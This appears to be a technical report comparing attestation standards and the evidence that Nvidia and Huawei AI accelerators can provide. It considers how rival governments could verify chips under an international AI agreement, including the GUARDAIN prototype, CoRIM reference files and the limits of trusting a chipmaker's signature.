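An AI server contains many devices that can answer SPDM requests. A remote verifier has to query each device separately, and each answer is signed separately. Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, point out that no signature ties these answers together, so the verifier has to work out which devices make up the server. The software that forwards the answers may also belong to an operator the verifier doesn't trust. That software cannot forge a device's signature, but it can drop or mislabel an answer.

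In the IETF's attestation architecture, the attester is the device that produces the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. An endorser vouches for the attester, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. When a customer rents an accelerator, the chip is the attester, the customer is the relying party, and the chipmaker is usually both endorser and reference value provider. Under an international agreement on AI, the relying party might be a foreign government that has no other contact with the server.

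### A signed set of claims

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is the IETF's general format for evidence. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines it as a set of claims about a device, in either a compact binary form or the text format JSON. Each claim has a standard label. In the binary form, for example, label 263 always means debug status, so a verifier can find that value without the maker's documentation. EAT leaves it to profiles to specify which claims a particular kind of device has to include.

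There are several ways to turn an SPDM answer into an EAT. The accelerator can sign a token itself and return it as one of its SPDM measurements, or software on the host can copy the SPDM answer into a token. Poirier and Fossati (2025), in *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation*, propose a layout for this. The token keeps the type of each measurement and can include the device's certificates, both nonces and the messages that the signature covers, so a remote verifier can repeat the signature check. The profile's list of hash algorithms includes SM3. Its entry for older devices that don't support SPDM contains only identifying codes and settings that the host has read, with no signature from the device. Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026) have since revised the proposal as *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*.

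Sun and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Nvidia, propose a third method that covers the whole server. The verifier sends a single nonce, which every device's answer must include. The server's own root of trust signs one token containing a hash of each answer, and the original answers travel with it. The verifier checks the token's signature, recalculates the hashes and then checks each device's own signature.

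The outer token can use only ECDSA on the P-384 curve and SHA-384, which are both Western algorithms. It carries the devices' answers in their original form, so a Chinese accelerator could still sign its own answer with SM2. The verifier would then need software for both SM2 and the Western algorithms.

This method has two gaps that would matter to a government checking for hidden chips. If the forwarding software leaves out a device before the root of trust signs, the verifier can detect the omission only if it has a list of what the server should contain. The token also doesn't prove which slot a device occupies or prevent a relay, in which a server could pass the verifier's request to an approved accelerator in another machine and present the answer as its own.

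### A file of expected values

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRIM, a file format for recording what the verifier should expect. A CoRIM file can hold reference values and endorsements. Endorsements cover facts that a device cannot measure about itself, such as a laboratory's test results.

An entry identifies a component, a measurement and the expected value. The value can also be a limit, so a chipmaker could tell verifiers to accept any firmware with a security version of 5 or higher. Several suppliers can describe parts of the same product, which suits a server with a Chinese accelerator and a network card from another country. The draft describes step by step how a verifier should combine the files and compare them with the evidence.

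CoRIM is also the most recent example of Huawei and Nvidia engineers working on the same attestation document. Its five authors include Wei Pan of Huawei, who also co-wrote the attestation architecture, and Thomas Fossati of Nvidia. The Nvidia connection is recent, since Fossati's drafts from October 2025 and June 2026 list his employer as Linaro, a software company.

### Firmware identities in certificates

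In the Trusted Computing Group (TCG)'s DICE design, a chip's keys depend on its measured firmware. TCG has defined certificate extensions that carry firmware measurements, so a verifier collects some of the evidence as it checks the certificate chain. A companion specification from 2022 covers the manifests and endorsements that manufacturers supply.

TCG also has a specification for "concise evidence", which lets a device report its measurements over SPDM in the same structure that CoRIM uses for reference values. The verifier can then match measurements to reference values entry by entry without translating the maker's private layout.

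### What data-centre operators ask for

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) makes many of SPDM's options mandatory. Palmer edited the text, with contributors from companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Intel. A device has to provide certificates, answer challenges and take fresh measurements every time. It must support SPDM 1.2 or later and report in either EAT or concise evidence. The measurements must cover everything that affects the device's security, including any debug mode that could weaken it.

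Palmer gives "which country's certified cryptographic algorithms" a component uses as an example of what attestation should reveal, but the list of algorithms for SPDM contains none of China's. The text first recommends this list and then says the profile requires it. It also says keys must follow NIST guidance. An accelerator that supported the listed algorithms as well as China's SM2 and SM3 could comply, but one that supported only the Chinese algorithms probably could not.

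The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* comes closest to a common report for data-centre devices, and it lists accelerators among its targets. Every token must contain a nonce, the debug status, the profile's identifier and the measurements. The profile permits only ECDSA on P-384 for signatures, which excludes SM2. The project plans separate profiles for post-quantum signatures that keep the same claims. A profile for SM2 could follow that pattern with little technical work, but someone would have to propose it and the project would have to agree.

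The standards are at different stages:

| Standard | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF attestation architecture | Roles and vocabulary | Published in 2023 |
| EAT | Signed claims | Published as an IETF Proposed Standard |
| Device assignment profile | SPDM answers inside an EAT | IETF working group adopted it in September 2026 |
| Composite platform profile | One report for a whole server | Individual proposal, September 2026 |
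| CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements | Twelfth working group draft, in the group's last call for comments |
| DICE Attestation Architecture | Evidence in certificates | Version 1.2, published in 2025 |
| Open Compute component requirements | What devices have to support | Version 1.1 from June 2023, since moved to GitHub |
| Open Compute EAT profile | Minimum contents of a report | Version 1.0 |

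### Nvidia's network cards

Nvidia publishes enough about its network devices for outsiders to build their own verifiers. The scheme began in August 2023 and reached version 5.0 in March 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists every measurement that the ConnectX-8 network card sends and which of them appear in the reference file:

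| Entry | What the card sends | In the reference file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement layout | Yes |
| 2, 11 | Hashes of two firmware programs | Yes |
| 3–6 | Hashes of firmware settings | Yes |
| 7–10 | Firmware versions and security versions | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the general hardware configuration | Yes |
| 13 | Hash of the individual card's hardware configuration | No |
| 14 | Whether anyone has used a debug token | Yes, with every bit at zero |
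| 15, 16 | Firmware identifiers that should match the card's certificates | Yes |
| 17, 51 | Codes for the maker and model | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security versions | No |
| 50 | Debug token details, including the card's unique identifier | No |

A verifier could check a card as follows:

1. It sends a nonce through the host, receives the signed measurements and checks the signature and certificate chain.
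2. It reads entry 1 to find out which layout the card uses.
3. It uses the model codes and firmware version to find the right CoRIM file on Nvidia's public service, and checks Nvidia's signature on the file.
4. It compares each value in the file with the card's answer.

If an engineer loaded a debug token onto the card, entry 14 would no longer be zero and the comparison would fail, even if all the firmware hashes were correct. The verifier needs its own policy for the entries that the file omits, such as the individual card's configuration.

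A verifier needs the layout version because an entry number can change meaning from one version to the next. Entry 14 was unused in version 1.1.0 and became the debug status in 1.2.0. The meanings also differ between products. Entry 3 is a hash of the firmware's second boot stage on the older ConnectX-7, but a hash of a server maker's settings on the ConnectX-8. If entries differ this much within one company's products, a verifier cannot interpret another maker's entries by number alone.

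The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* describes a ConnectX-7 file that a contributor decoded in April 2025. The file contained the layout version and four firmware hashes, all for firmware release 28.39.4082. Its entries named Nvidia as the vendor but not the product, which the reader had to infer from the file's name. The file didn't state a profile, and the signer's certificate was at a separate web address. The contributor also had to strip out two outer labels that a later CoRIM draft had abolished.

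These are minor faults, but each one means extra code for the verifier. At the time, ConnectX-7 was the only product on the service with CoRIM files, and Nvidia's GPUs used an older format. Nvidia now also offers CoRIM files for ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, but they still follow the sixth draft of the format rather than the twelfth.

Nvidia says attestation on these devices uses SPDM 1.1, which is below the Open Compute minimum, although the ConnectX-8 documentation also covers later versions. Sun and colleagues note that in versions 1.0 and 1.1 the signature on the measurements does not cover the opening negotiation, so they advise verifiers that need this protection to require 1.2.

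### What a Chinese maker would have to publish

For an outside verifier to check a Chinese accelerator in the same way, its maker would have to publish:

- the top certificate for its chips, and a way to find out which certificates it has revoked
- the algorithms its chips use for signatures and hashes
- an explanation of every measurement, for each layout and model
- a signed file of expected values for every firmware release, which should stay online after newer releases appear
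- the certificate of whoever signs those files
- a public index that leads from a chip's answer to the right file
- guidance on values that may legitimately vary, and on firmware that is no longer safe.

The maker would not have to release its source code, because a hash does not reveal the firmware it was computed from. The main burden is maintaining the files of expected values. If one were missing, a chip running approved firmware would fail, and the verifier couldn't distinguish it from a chip running unapproved firmware. Publishing the expected values would let outsiders repeat the comparison, though they might still distrust the company that signed them.

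### What a common profile would add

Even if Huawei and Nvidia both published such files, a verifier would need separate rules for each company. A common profile would settle the contents of the report in advance. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that cloud customers need only a small set of signals, which confirm the vendor, the serial number and the intended software version. Rules for AI chips would need a similar set, plus the debug state:

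| Claim | What the standards provide | What makers would still have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and model | EAT codes, optional in the Open Compute profile | How finely to distinguish models |
| Unique identity | A permanent EAT identifier, also optional | To include it in every report, and who may see it |
| Firmware version | Fields for the version, security version and hash | Which programs to list and what to call them |
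| Debug state | Five EAT levels, mandatory in the Open Compute profile | Which levels are acceptable |
| Freshness | A nonce, mandatory in the Open Compute profile | The nonce's length and the maximum age of the measurements |

A shared field isn't enough. For example, EAT lets each manufacturer decide how detailed its model code should be. A company could give the same code to a restricted accelerator and to a slower version that it may export freely, and the report would then be useless for enforcing the restriction.

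Debug status is better defined, but its levels still have to be read carefully. At EAT's second-highest level, "disabled permanently", the manufacturer can still enable debugging. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer but not to a government that suspects the manufacturer of helping its rival.

The existing documents already differ on small points of naming. The Open Compute Project and Sun et al. specify the same signature method, but one identifies it as algorithm −51 and the other as −35. The example token in the Open Compute profile labels debug value 2 as "disabled", but in EAT that value means debugging has been off since the device started. Software that follows one document literally could reject or misread a report that follows another.

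Proving that a report is fresh raises similar problems. The Open Compute profile accepts nonces of 8 to 64 bytes, while Sun and colleagues require exactly 32. The 2025 draft by Poirier and Fossati requires 64, which is too long for SPDM's 32-byte field, so a host would need an agreed way to derive the shorter nonce from the longer one. To prevent devices from returning old measurements with a new nonce, a common profile would also need something like the Open Compute rule that devices measure themselves again for each request.

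Another option is to standardise verifiers' results and leave the chips' reports as they are. Dittakavi, Xia and Yu (2026), from Microsoft and Intel, have drafted a common result for Intel-based virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The draft covers only that cloud and that combination of American hardware. Adding a Huawei accelerator would still require the same published files.

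### Location and computation

EAT has a claim for location, expressed as latitude and longitude, but the device may have stored the coordinates hours earlier, and the standard does not specify how a chip should prove them. Two proposals address parts of this problem. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes a format for a verifier's conclusion about where a device is, since laws usually refer to jurisdictions rather than coordinates. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (IETF, 2026) aims to provide hardware-based proof that an untampered machine is inside an approved area. Both are individual drafts without the IETF's endorsement, so there is still no standard way to prove a device's location.

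No current standard defines a claim for the amount of computation an accelerator has performed, and none of these 2026 drafts proposes one. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, includes controls for AI workloads, among them a check on the integrity of a model's weights. This check could help a customer confirm that a server has loaded the right model, but it wouldn't show how long the model was trained.

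The closest existing claim is uptime, the number of seconds since the device started. Multiplying it by the chip's peak speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed since then. An accelerator capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second that has been on for 30 days can have performed at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. An idle chip would report the same uptime as a busy one, and a restart resets the count. The Open Compute profile makes uptime optional and warns that verifiers typically cannot confirm such claims.

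The standards also lack claims for whether a job trained a model or ran one, and for which other accelerators took part. The composite proposal covers a single server, while a large training run uses thousands of chips. The Open Compute Project allows five private claims, which should be no more than 100 bytes each, and a chipmaker could put a usage counter in one of them. But if Huawei counted 8-bit operations and Nvidia counted 16-bit ones, a regulator could not add the totals. A common profile would therefore have to define the unit as well as the field.

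## What Chinese and Western accelerators send today

Nvidia's GPUs and network cards respond to SPDM requests, and anyone who owns one can test this. Huawei says that its Ascend accelerators can report their identity and security status, but its main public description of the feature does not name the protocol used to send the report. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the same host software could query both companies' chips.

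### Nvidia's GPUs and network cards

The signed SPDM report from a Hopper GPU covers only part of the machine that handles the customer's data. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues compare their design with 13 others and note that Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, also needs a protected virtual machine on the host's processor. The driver inside that virtual machine handles data before it reaches the GPU, so the customer has to trust the driver too.

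A careful customer therefore needs two reports, one from the host's processor covering the virtual machine and one from the GPU. SPDM helps with the GPU's report but does not make the processor's easier to read. Intel and AMD have built SPDM into TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, their schemes for attaching devices to protected virtual machines. These schemes cover the host's side of the exchange, so they don't show what Intel's and AMD's own accelerators send.

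Nvidia's network cards are better documented than its GPUs. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM commands that the cards support. Seven cover the opening negotiation, certificates, challenges and measurements, and the eighth lets the host ask again for a response that the card needed more time to prepare.

The cards' listed capabilities are certificates, challenges and signed measurements. The list does not include the flag for fresh measurements or the commands for setting up an encrypted session. Without fresh measurements, the values a verifier receives may date from the card's last reset, even if the signature covers a new nonce. Both features are optional in SPDM, but the Open Compute Project requires a card to be able to measure itself again for each request.

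Nvidia lists only ECDSA on the P-384 curve for signatures and SHA-384 for hashes. A server that offered only SM2 and SM3 would get no signed answer from these cards. The cards use SPDM 1.1, which probably predates the protocol's support for the Chinese algorithms, so Nvidia would probably have to move them to a newer version to add SM2 and SM3.

All of this is Nvidia's own account of its products. But a customer could easily expose a false statement about the protocol by sending a card the listed commands and comparing its responses with the documentation.

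### What Huawei says an Ascend reports

Huawei calls its Ascend accelerators neural processing units, or NPUs. In a September security white paper, Huawei (2025) says that these NPUs have a built-in hardware root of trust, check their firmware at start-up and support DICE, the Trusted Computing Group's method of tying a chip's keys to its measured firmware. The small controllers that manage Ascend servers have their own root of trust.

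DICE support is a useful sign of compatibility, but not proof of it. It means Huawei and several Western companies derive device identities in a similar way, and TCG has already defined certificate extensions to carry the resulting measurements. But a chip can use DICE internally without those extensions, or deliver its certificates through a private protocol instead of SPDM.

Huawei says that the attestation also covers important files, access-control policies and the NPU's running status, which the system keeps measuring after start-up. A verifier could then detect later changes that a single measurement at start-up would miss. The access-control policies matter because Huawei plans to use them on its next-generation platform to limit what cluster management software can reach. An operator who loosened a policy could expose a customer's model without altering any firmware.

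Ascend also has a trusted execution environment that Huawei calls NPU TEE. A hardware component isolates the NPU's memory from the host, so neither the host's operating system nor its administrators can read the model or the user's data. The NPU clears its memory before switching to another user. It also generates what Huawei describes as a measurement report containing its identity and security status.

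This description shows that Huawei has an attestation feature in mind, but it lacks the detail needed to write a verifier. Huawei does not give the layout of the report, the algorithm used to sign it, the firmware that each measurement covers or the certificate at the top of the chain. It also names no Ascend model, so a buyer cannot tell from the white paper which chips have the feature. In a general notice at the front, Huawei warns that some of the features described may not be included in what a customer has bought.

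Huawei's white paper never mentions SPDM, though it names other standards, including TPM, DICE, TLS and Arm's design for confidential computing. Huawei could still use SPDM in Ascend servers and have no reason to mention it, because the paper covers everything from storage to optical modules in about 50 pages, and the protocol often runs between components inside a server, where customers never see it.

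Huawei is more specific about certification, saying that several pieces of software, including the start-up firmware and the firmware of the hardware security module, have passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels EAL4 or EAL5+. Such an evaluation can support a claim that the firmware resists tampering. It provides little evidence of compatibility, because a laboratory can certify a chip whose reports only the manufacturer's software can read.

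The most clearly compatible part of an Ascend server is the TPM, which is separate from the accelerator. According to Huawei, the servers work with standard TPMs, whose reports follow a TCG specification that Western software already supports. For example, when a phone cannot handle a request to Huawei's AI assistant, Celia, it encrypts the request and sends it to the cloud. A cloud node can receive the data only after passing an attestation check based on its TPM. The model then runs inside the Ascend's protected environment.

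The check Huawei describes here covers the server. It lets the phone check which software the server has recorded in its TPM, but a TPM cannot independently confirm what an accelerator is running. Huawei may check the NPU separately, but it does not describe that step. An American cloud company could therefore probably read the TPM's part of the evidence from an Ascend server today without learning anything reliable about the server's accelerators.

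### The GUARDAIN prototype

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory have published much more detail about a prototype called GUARDAIN, which succeeds an earlier design called Ascend-CC and runs on an Ascend 910A with modified firmware. Dhar and colleagues designed it for a cloud in which the model owner, the data owner and the cloud provider do not trust one another.

The three parties have to trust only the NPU. A run goes roughly as follows:

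1. The NPU starts with firmware that Huawei has signed, and measures it.
2. The root of trust on the chip attests to the NPU's state and derives keys. The model owner and the data owner each use them to set up a separate encrypted channel.
3. The host loads the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory, but it cannot read either.
4. The NPU removes the host's access to that memory and only then decrypts the contents.
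5. The NPU runs the model, encrypts the result and gives the host access to the memory again.

The host still has one way to interfere, because its software turns the model into a list of tasks for the NPU. In an example from Dhar and colleagues, the host's software creates tasks to copy two matrices to the NPU, multiply them and copy the result back. A dishonest host could add a task that copies the model's secret parameters out of the NPU. Every piece of firmware would still have the right hash, so an ordinary firmware report would not reveal the theft.

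GUARDAIN therefore adds "task attestation", which checks the integrity of the planned computation before it begins. None of the other 13 designs in its designers' comparison has this feature, although one checks individual tasks.

Task attestation is interesting for AI governance because none of the standard formats includes a claim about what an accelerator has computed. A verified list of tasks comes closer to that than a firmware hash does. In principle, a regulator could use such lists to estimate how many operations a chip had performed, or to distinguish training from running a finished model. But the researchers did not design the feature for this purpose, and GUARDAIN protects the model's owner from the host. Under an international agreement, that owner might be the party other governments wanted to check, and would have little reason to reveal the list.

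### How GUARDAIN differs from Nvidia's design

In Nvidia's design, a customer has to trust the GPU, the host's processor and the software in the protected virtual machine. GUARDAIN lets the customer treat the whole host as hostile, so a security flaw in the processor's protected environment would not expose the model, and a verifier would need evidence from only one chip.

That would be an advantage in cross-border checks. A foreign verifier examining a protected Nvidia GPU would also have to accept a report from the host's processor, which another company made. With GUARDAIN, the verifier could ignore the processor, whether it came from Intel, Hygon or Huawei.

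As a tradeoff, GUARDAIN supports only one customer per NPU at a time, whereas an H100 can serve several. The researchers argue that this matters less for large language models, which often fill an accelerator's memory anyway. They also leave out of scope denial of service, in which the host refuses to run the job, and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

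The reported slowdowns are tiny:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-neo-125M | 0.91% |
| Running Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B | 0.028% |
| Training ResNet152, an image model | 0.00034% |
| Training NanoGPT-162M | 0.16% |

The input for the two language models in the first rows was about 2,000 tokens long. These figures measure the slowdown from the whole protection scheme, including encryption, not just from producing a report. The smaller language model slowed down more, probably because the extra work is fairly fixed and takes up a larger share of a short run.

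The training results are harder to apply to large AI projects. NanoGPT-162M has 162 million parameters, while leading models have many times more and are trained on thousands of connected chips. The 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, and Dhar and colleagues found that a single chip could not run a 13-billion-parameter model with inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. The low overhead in these tests is good evidence that attestation need not slow down one accelerator, but it is weak evidence about a cluster, where chips also have to authenticate one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

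### What altered firmware shows about the shipping chip

GUARDAIN required changes to the NPU's firmware, its driver, other software that runs the chip, and the small programs that carry out individual operations, but no new hardware. The 910A already had a hardware security module, measured boot and a way to block the host's access to memory. The prototype therefore shows that Huawei could give this chip strong attestation through software.

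The paper does not show that a 910A in a customer's server can do the same. The customer's chip runs Huawei's standard firmware, which may produce a simpler report or none at all. Customers probably can't install the researchers' version, because the chip is supposed to accept only firmware that Huawei has signed. Readers can inspect the design in the paper, but only Huawei can put it into ordinary products.

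Proposals for verifying AI agreements often assume that older accelerators without attestation would need replacing or closer monitoring. If a firmware update could add attestation to some of them, the cost would fall sharply. Huawei would have to be willing to release the update, and verifiers would need proof that a given chip was running it. The chip's root of trust could provide that proof if its keys depended on the measured firmware, as they do in DICE.

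Like GUARDAIN, the white paper's NPU TEE treats the NPU as the trust boundary and the host as potentially hostile. Huawei may have developed the product from the research, but how much of the prototype it used is unconfirmed. The white paper does not mention task attestation. Whether the prototype uses SPDM to deliver its reports is also unconfirmed.

All the prototype's authors worked for Huawei when they did the research, so they had an interest in a good result. But they reported specific workloads and numbers that other researchers could try to reproduce if Huawei gave them the firmware. The white paper makes broader claims about Ascend products and includes much less that anyone could test.

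### Attaching a device without identifying it

An accelerator is useful to a protected virtual machine only if the two can exchange data safely. In the Western approach, the host first uses SPDM to authenticate the accelerator. A PCI-SIG scheme called the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) then gives the virtual machine exclusive control of it.

Huawei has developed an alternative called Confidential Device Assignment, or CoDA. Huawei argues that hardware scheduling problems, slow updates to bus standards and an immature ecosystem have held back approaches such as TDISP, which usually need new chips or protocols on both the processor and device sides. CoDA puts the controls on the processor's side. A component in Huawei's Kunpeng server processors filters traffic to and from the device, and a separate address table ensures that only the protected virtual machine can reach the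 device.

CoDA works with existing accelerators, storage drives and network cards. Huawei states that the devices do not need to support authentication or encryption. An operator could therefore protect a virtual machine's devices from the host's software without waiting for new hardware. In tests with storage drives, protected virtual machines using CoDA read and wrote data as fast as ordinary ones.

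But CoDA restricts access to an accelerator without verifying what the accelerator is. Suppose a technician replaces an accelerator with a modified card that copies everything it receives. With SPDM and TDISP, the virtual machine can request the new card's certificate and measurements, and refuse to use the card if they are wrong. With CoDA alone, the processor still prevents other software from reaching the card, but the virtual machine has no proof of what the card is and could send its data straight to the attacker.

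Someone who can tap the physical link may pose a similar risk. Huawei says CoDA aims to encrypt the path to the device, but a card that cannot decrypt data has to receive it in readable form. So at least for such cards, the protection seems to depend on isolating the path rather than encrypting the data all the way to the device.

Most importantly for a foreign verifier, successful use of CoDA is not evidence of which accelerator is in the server. The processor's signed report about the protected virtual machine could be truthful whatever device is at the other end of the link.

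Huawei describes a stronger arrangement for its own chips. Its combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform has one root of trust in the NPU and another in the processor, and both sides undergo measurement and remote attestation. A "security interconnection protocol" connects the two sides' protected environments over the link between them.

Huawei does not identify this protocol. From the description, it could be SPDM, SPDM with additions or something Huawei developed itself. The difference matters little to a customer who buys the whole platform from Huawei, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to put an Ascend in a server with an Intel processor, because that server would have to support the protocol to start the exchange.

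### Kunpeng and Huawei Cloud

Huawei's approach to standards varies by product. For its Kunpeng processors, it has tried to stay close to a design that other companies also use, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which creates protected spaces for virtual machines. Arm is the British company whose processor architecture Kunpeng uses. In September 2025, Huawei said that Arm servers on the market did not yet fully support CCA in hardware, so it had built virtCCA, which provides CCA's main features on existing chips and keeps interfaces compatible with Arm's. Huawei planned to add native hardware support later.

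The compatibility extends to some of the software that requests attestation. Huawei uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged applications in protected virtual machines. When an application starts, the system collects hashes of its software and settings, adds evidence from virtCCA and sends the result to a verifier. The application receives sensitive data only after the check succeeds. Huawei also offers secGear, a software layer that hides the differences between types of protected hardware and provides one procedure for obtaining attestation.

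This suggests that Huawei will adopt shared interfaces when they suit it. It also shows how Chinese and Western hardware might work together above the SPDM level, through common software that accepts several kinds of raw evidence. But these examples concern processors, and a program that can request a report from virtCCA cannot necessarily request one from an Ascend accelerator.

Huawei Cloud's QingTian system uses DICE to authenticate servers. For small protected environments called enclaves, it uses a security module that works much like a TPM. Huawei says it redefined both the measurements and the attestation protocols for its cloud, so software written for an ordinary TPM may not be able to parse the results.

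Huawei Cloud also checks the reports. If an enclave needs to decrypt a file, for example, it creates a key pair and puts the public key in an attestation document. It sends the document and the encrypted data to Huawei's key management service. The service verifies the document, checks the customer's access rules, decrypts the data and re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can read it. Each Huawei Cloud deployment has its own certificate authority for attestation.

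The customer can decide which enclaves may use a key, but a Huawei service performs the check. Nvidia has a similar role through its cloud verifier, but its customers can also run the check themselves. Whether Huawei offers that choice for Ascend reports is unconfirmed.

Huawei plans to extend this system to accelerators. Under its xEnclave proposal, an NPU would have to authenticate itself before joining a protected group. Roots of trust spread over several pieces of hardware would check the NPU's identity and measurements and add the result to a running record. A customer could then request one report for the entire group.

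The IETF proposal for a single report on a whole server keeps each device's original signed evidence, whereas Huawei describes storing the results of checks by its own roots of trust. If those results were sent without the NPU's original evidence, an outside verifier could confirm only that Huawei's system had accepted the chip.

Another Huawei design, Unisec, applies a similar check to networks of accelerators. It forms groups for particular tasks and admits only chips that have passed a measurement check. The members then share a master key for encrypting their traffic. A record of these groups could help show which accelerators took part in a training run, which the standard report formats cannot express. Huawei presents the groups only as a way to keep unapproved machines out, and does not describe how an outsider could see which chips belonged to them.

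### UnifiedBus

Much of the work on connecting SPDM to accelerators assumes that the accelerators use PCI Express. Huawei is moving some of its systems to its own link, UnifiedBus, which lets processors and accelerators in different machines read one another's memory directly. According to *OpenURMA* (Li, 2026), Huawei published the specification in 2025 and has built the technology into its Ascend 950 chips.

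Li built an open implementation of UnifiedBus's transport and transaction layers from the public specification. Fetching 64 bytes from another machine took about 500 nanoseconds, compared with 2,186 for a conventional network design. The lower latency helps explain why Huawei would want to move away from PCI Express. The implementation also shows that outsiders can use at least part of the specification without Huawei's code. Because it covers only those two layers, it is not evidence about how an Ascend 950 proves its identity.

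SPDM messages could in principle run over UnifiedBus, because they do not depend on a particular type of link. But someone would have to define how UnifiedBus carries them, as PCI-SIG and DMTF have done for PCI Express. Without agreed rules, devices from Huawei and another company could both support SPDM and still be unable to exchange a request.

In its white paper, Huawei listed device authentication for UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese) among its future plans, along with link encryption and controls on who may use each port. It also expected UnifiedBus to support hardware-based attestation for whole clusters. These plans date from September 2025. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* reports that version 2.0.1 of the specification came out on May 30, 2026, with new guidance on integrating firmware and operating systems.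 It is unconfirmed whether the specification now requires device authentication, or whether it uses SPDM for it.

*UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE)*, a July 2026 document by three Huawei engineers (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), explains how to carry UnifiedBus traffic over ordinary data-centre networks. It leaves security to the main specification and adds no security extensions.

Their proposal's integrity check is a 32-bit checksum, not a signature. It can catch accidental damage, but an attacker who altered a packet could calculate a new checksum. The proposal also keeps groups of machines apart by labelling their traffic with a 24-bit number and a single privilege bit. Ordinary Ethernet has no equivalent of the privilege bit, so a switch normally discards the bit when traffic moves to Ethernet and assigns high privilege when it returns to UnifiedBus. These labels control where a packet may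 go but do not prove which chip sent it.

### Hygon, T-Head and the other Chinese designers

It is unconfirmed whether accelerators from Hygon, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren or MetaX, another Chinese GPU designer, support SPDM. Alibaba helped write the protocol, but T-Head may use something else in an accelerator that stays inside Alibaba's data centres.

The table shows how uneven the evidence is.

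| Device | What it reports | SPDM support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper GPUs | Signed measurements of the driver and firmware | Yes | Nvidia's documentation and a user's account |
| Nvidia network cards | Signed measurements of firmware and settings | Yes, version 1.1 | Nvidia's documentation and public reference files |
| Huawei Ascend NPUs | Identity and security status | Unconfirmed | Huawei's white paper |
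| Ascend 910A with GUARDAIN | State of the NPU and its planned tasks | Unconfirmed | Research prototype |
| Hygon, T-Head, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX accelerators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |

A laboratory with one of these chips could start to fill the gaps with fairly little effort by connecting the chip to a host and sending an SPDM version request. A valid reply would show that the chip supports the protocol on that link. The laboratory could then request the chip's capabilities and offer both Western and Chinese algorithms, so that a chip limited to SM2 would not appear to have failed.

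If the chip did not reply, the result would be harder to interpret. The chip might support SPDM but answer only its own management controller, need a setting that the manufacturer had left off, or use a link for which nobody has published SPDM rules. The laboratory would have to ask the manufacturer, or watch the traffic inside one of the manufacturer's own servers, before concluding that the chip did not support SPDM.

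## Who would trust whose signature

Even if Chinese and American accelerators sent the same kind of report, each maker would control the evidence about its own chips. It runs the process that gives a chip its key, signs the chip's certificate and publishes the reference values. A verifier in a rival country has to trust both the maker and the government that can give the maker orders.

### Two perfectly formed reports

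Suppose Huawei has added SPDM to an Ascend accelerator in Shanghai, and the accelerator sends a report to a US government verifier. The nonce matches, the certificate chain leads to Huawei's root certificate, and every measurement matches a value Huawei has published. A Chinese government verifier receives an equally good report from an Nvidia GPU in Texas.

Without trusting the other country's chipmaker, each verifier may conclude that:

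- someone with a key that the maker certified signed the report after receiving the nonce
- nobody changed the report on the way
- the reported values match the published ones.

Each verifier needs the maker to be honest before it can conclude that:

- the key exists only inside one real accelerator
- the chip measured the firmware it is actually running
- the approved firmware has no hidden functions.

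Huawei could defeat the check without breaking any cryptography. It could create a key on an ordinary server, certify it and send valid reports for an accelerator that does not exist. It could keep a copy of a real chip's factory secret and use it to sign false reports. It could also build a chip whose read-only code reports the approved hash no matter what firmware it loads. Nvidia could do all of this too. Even a company that does not want to cheat might have to obey a secret order from its government.

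The operator of the data centre matters as well as the maker:

| Accelerator and location | US verifier | Chinese verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in the United States | Trusts the maker and can inspect the site | Trusts neither the maker nor the operator |
| Nvidia GPU in China | Trusts the maker but not the operator | Can inspect the site but does not trust the maker |
| Ascend in China | Trusts neither the maker nor the operator | Trusts the maker and can inspect the site |

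Attestation works best when the verifier trusts the chip's maker and doubts its operator, as when a customer rents an Nvidia GPU from an unfamiliar cloud company. The US government is in a similar position when it checks an exported Nvidia chip. But under an agreement between the US and China, each government would mostly be checking chips that the other side had both designed and installed.

### What the proposals ask of chips

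*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) imagines a treaty under which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and governments report the chips' locations to an international organisation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes chips that track their own location or report forbidden uses. It treats both as long-term goals, because the countries that make advanced chips would have to agree on manufacturing rules.

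*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, gives the most detailed treatment. In one of its schemes, a chip signs a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved firmware, might stop the owner from deleting certificates or failing to create them. The certificates would supply information that current report formats omit about what an accelerator has computed.

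Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the main obstacles to relying on chips' own security features. Their leading example is verification between the United States and China.

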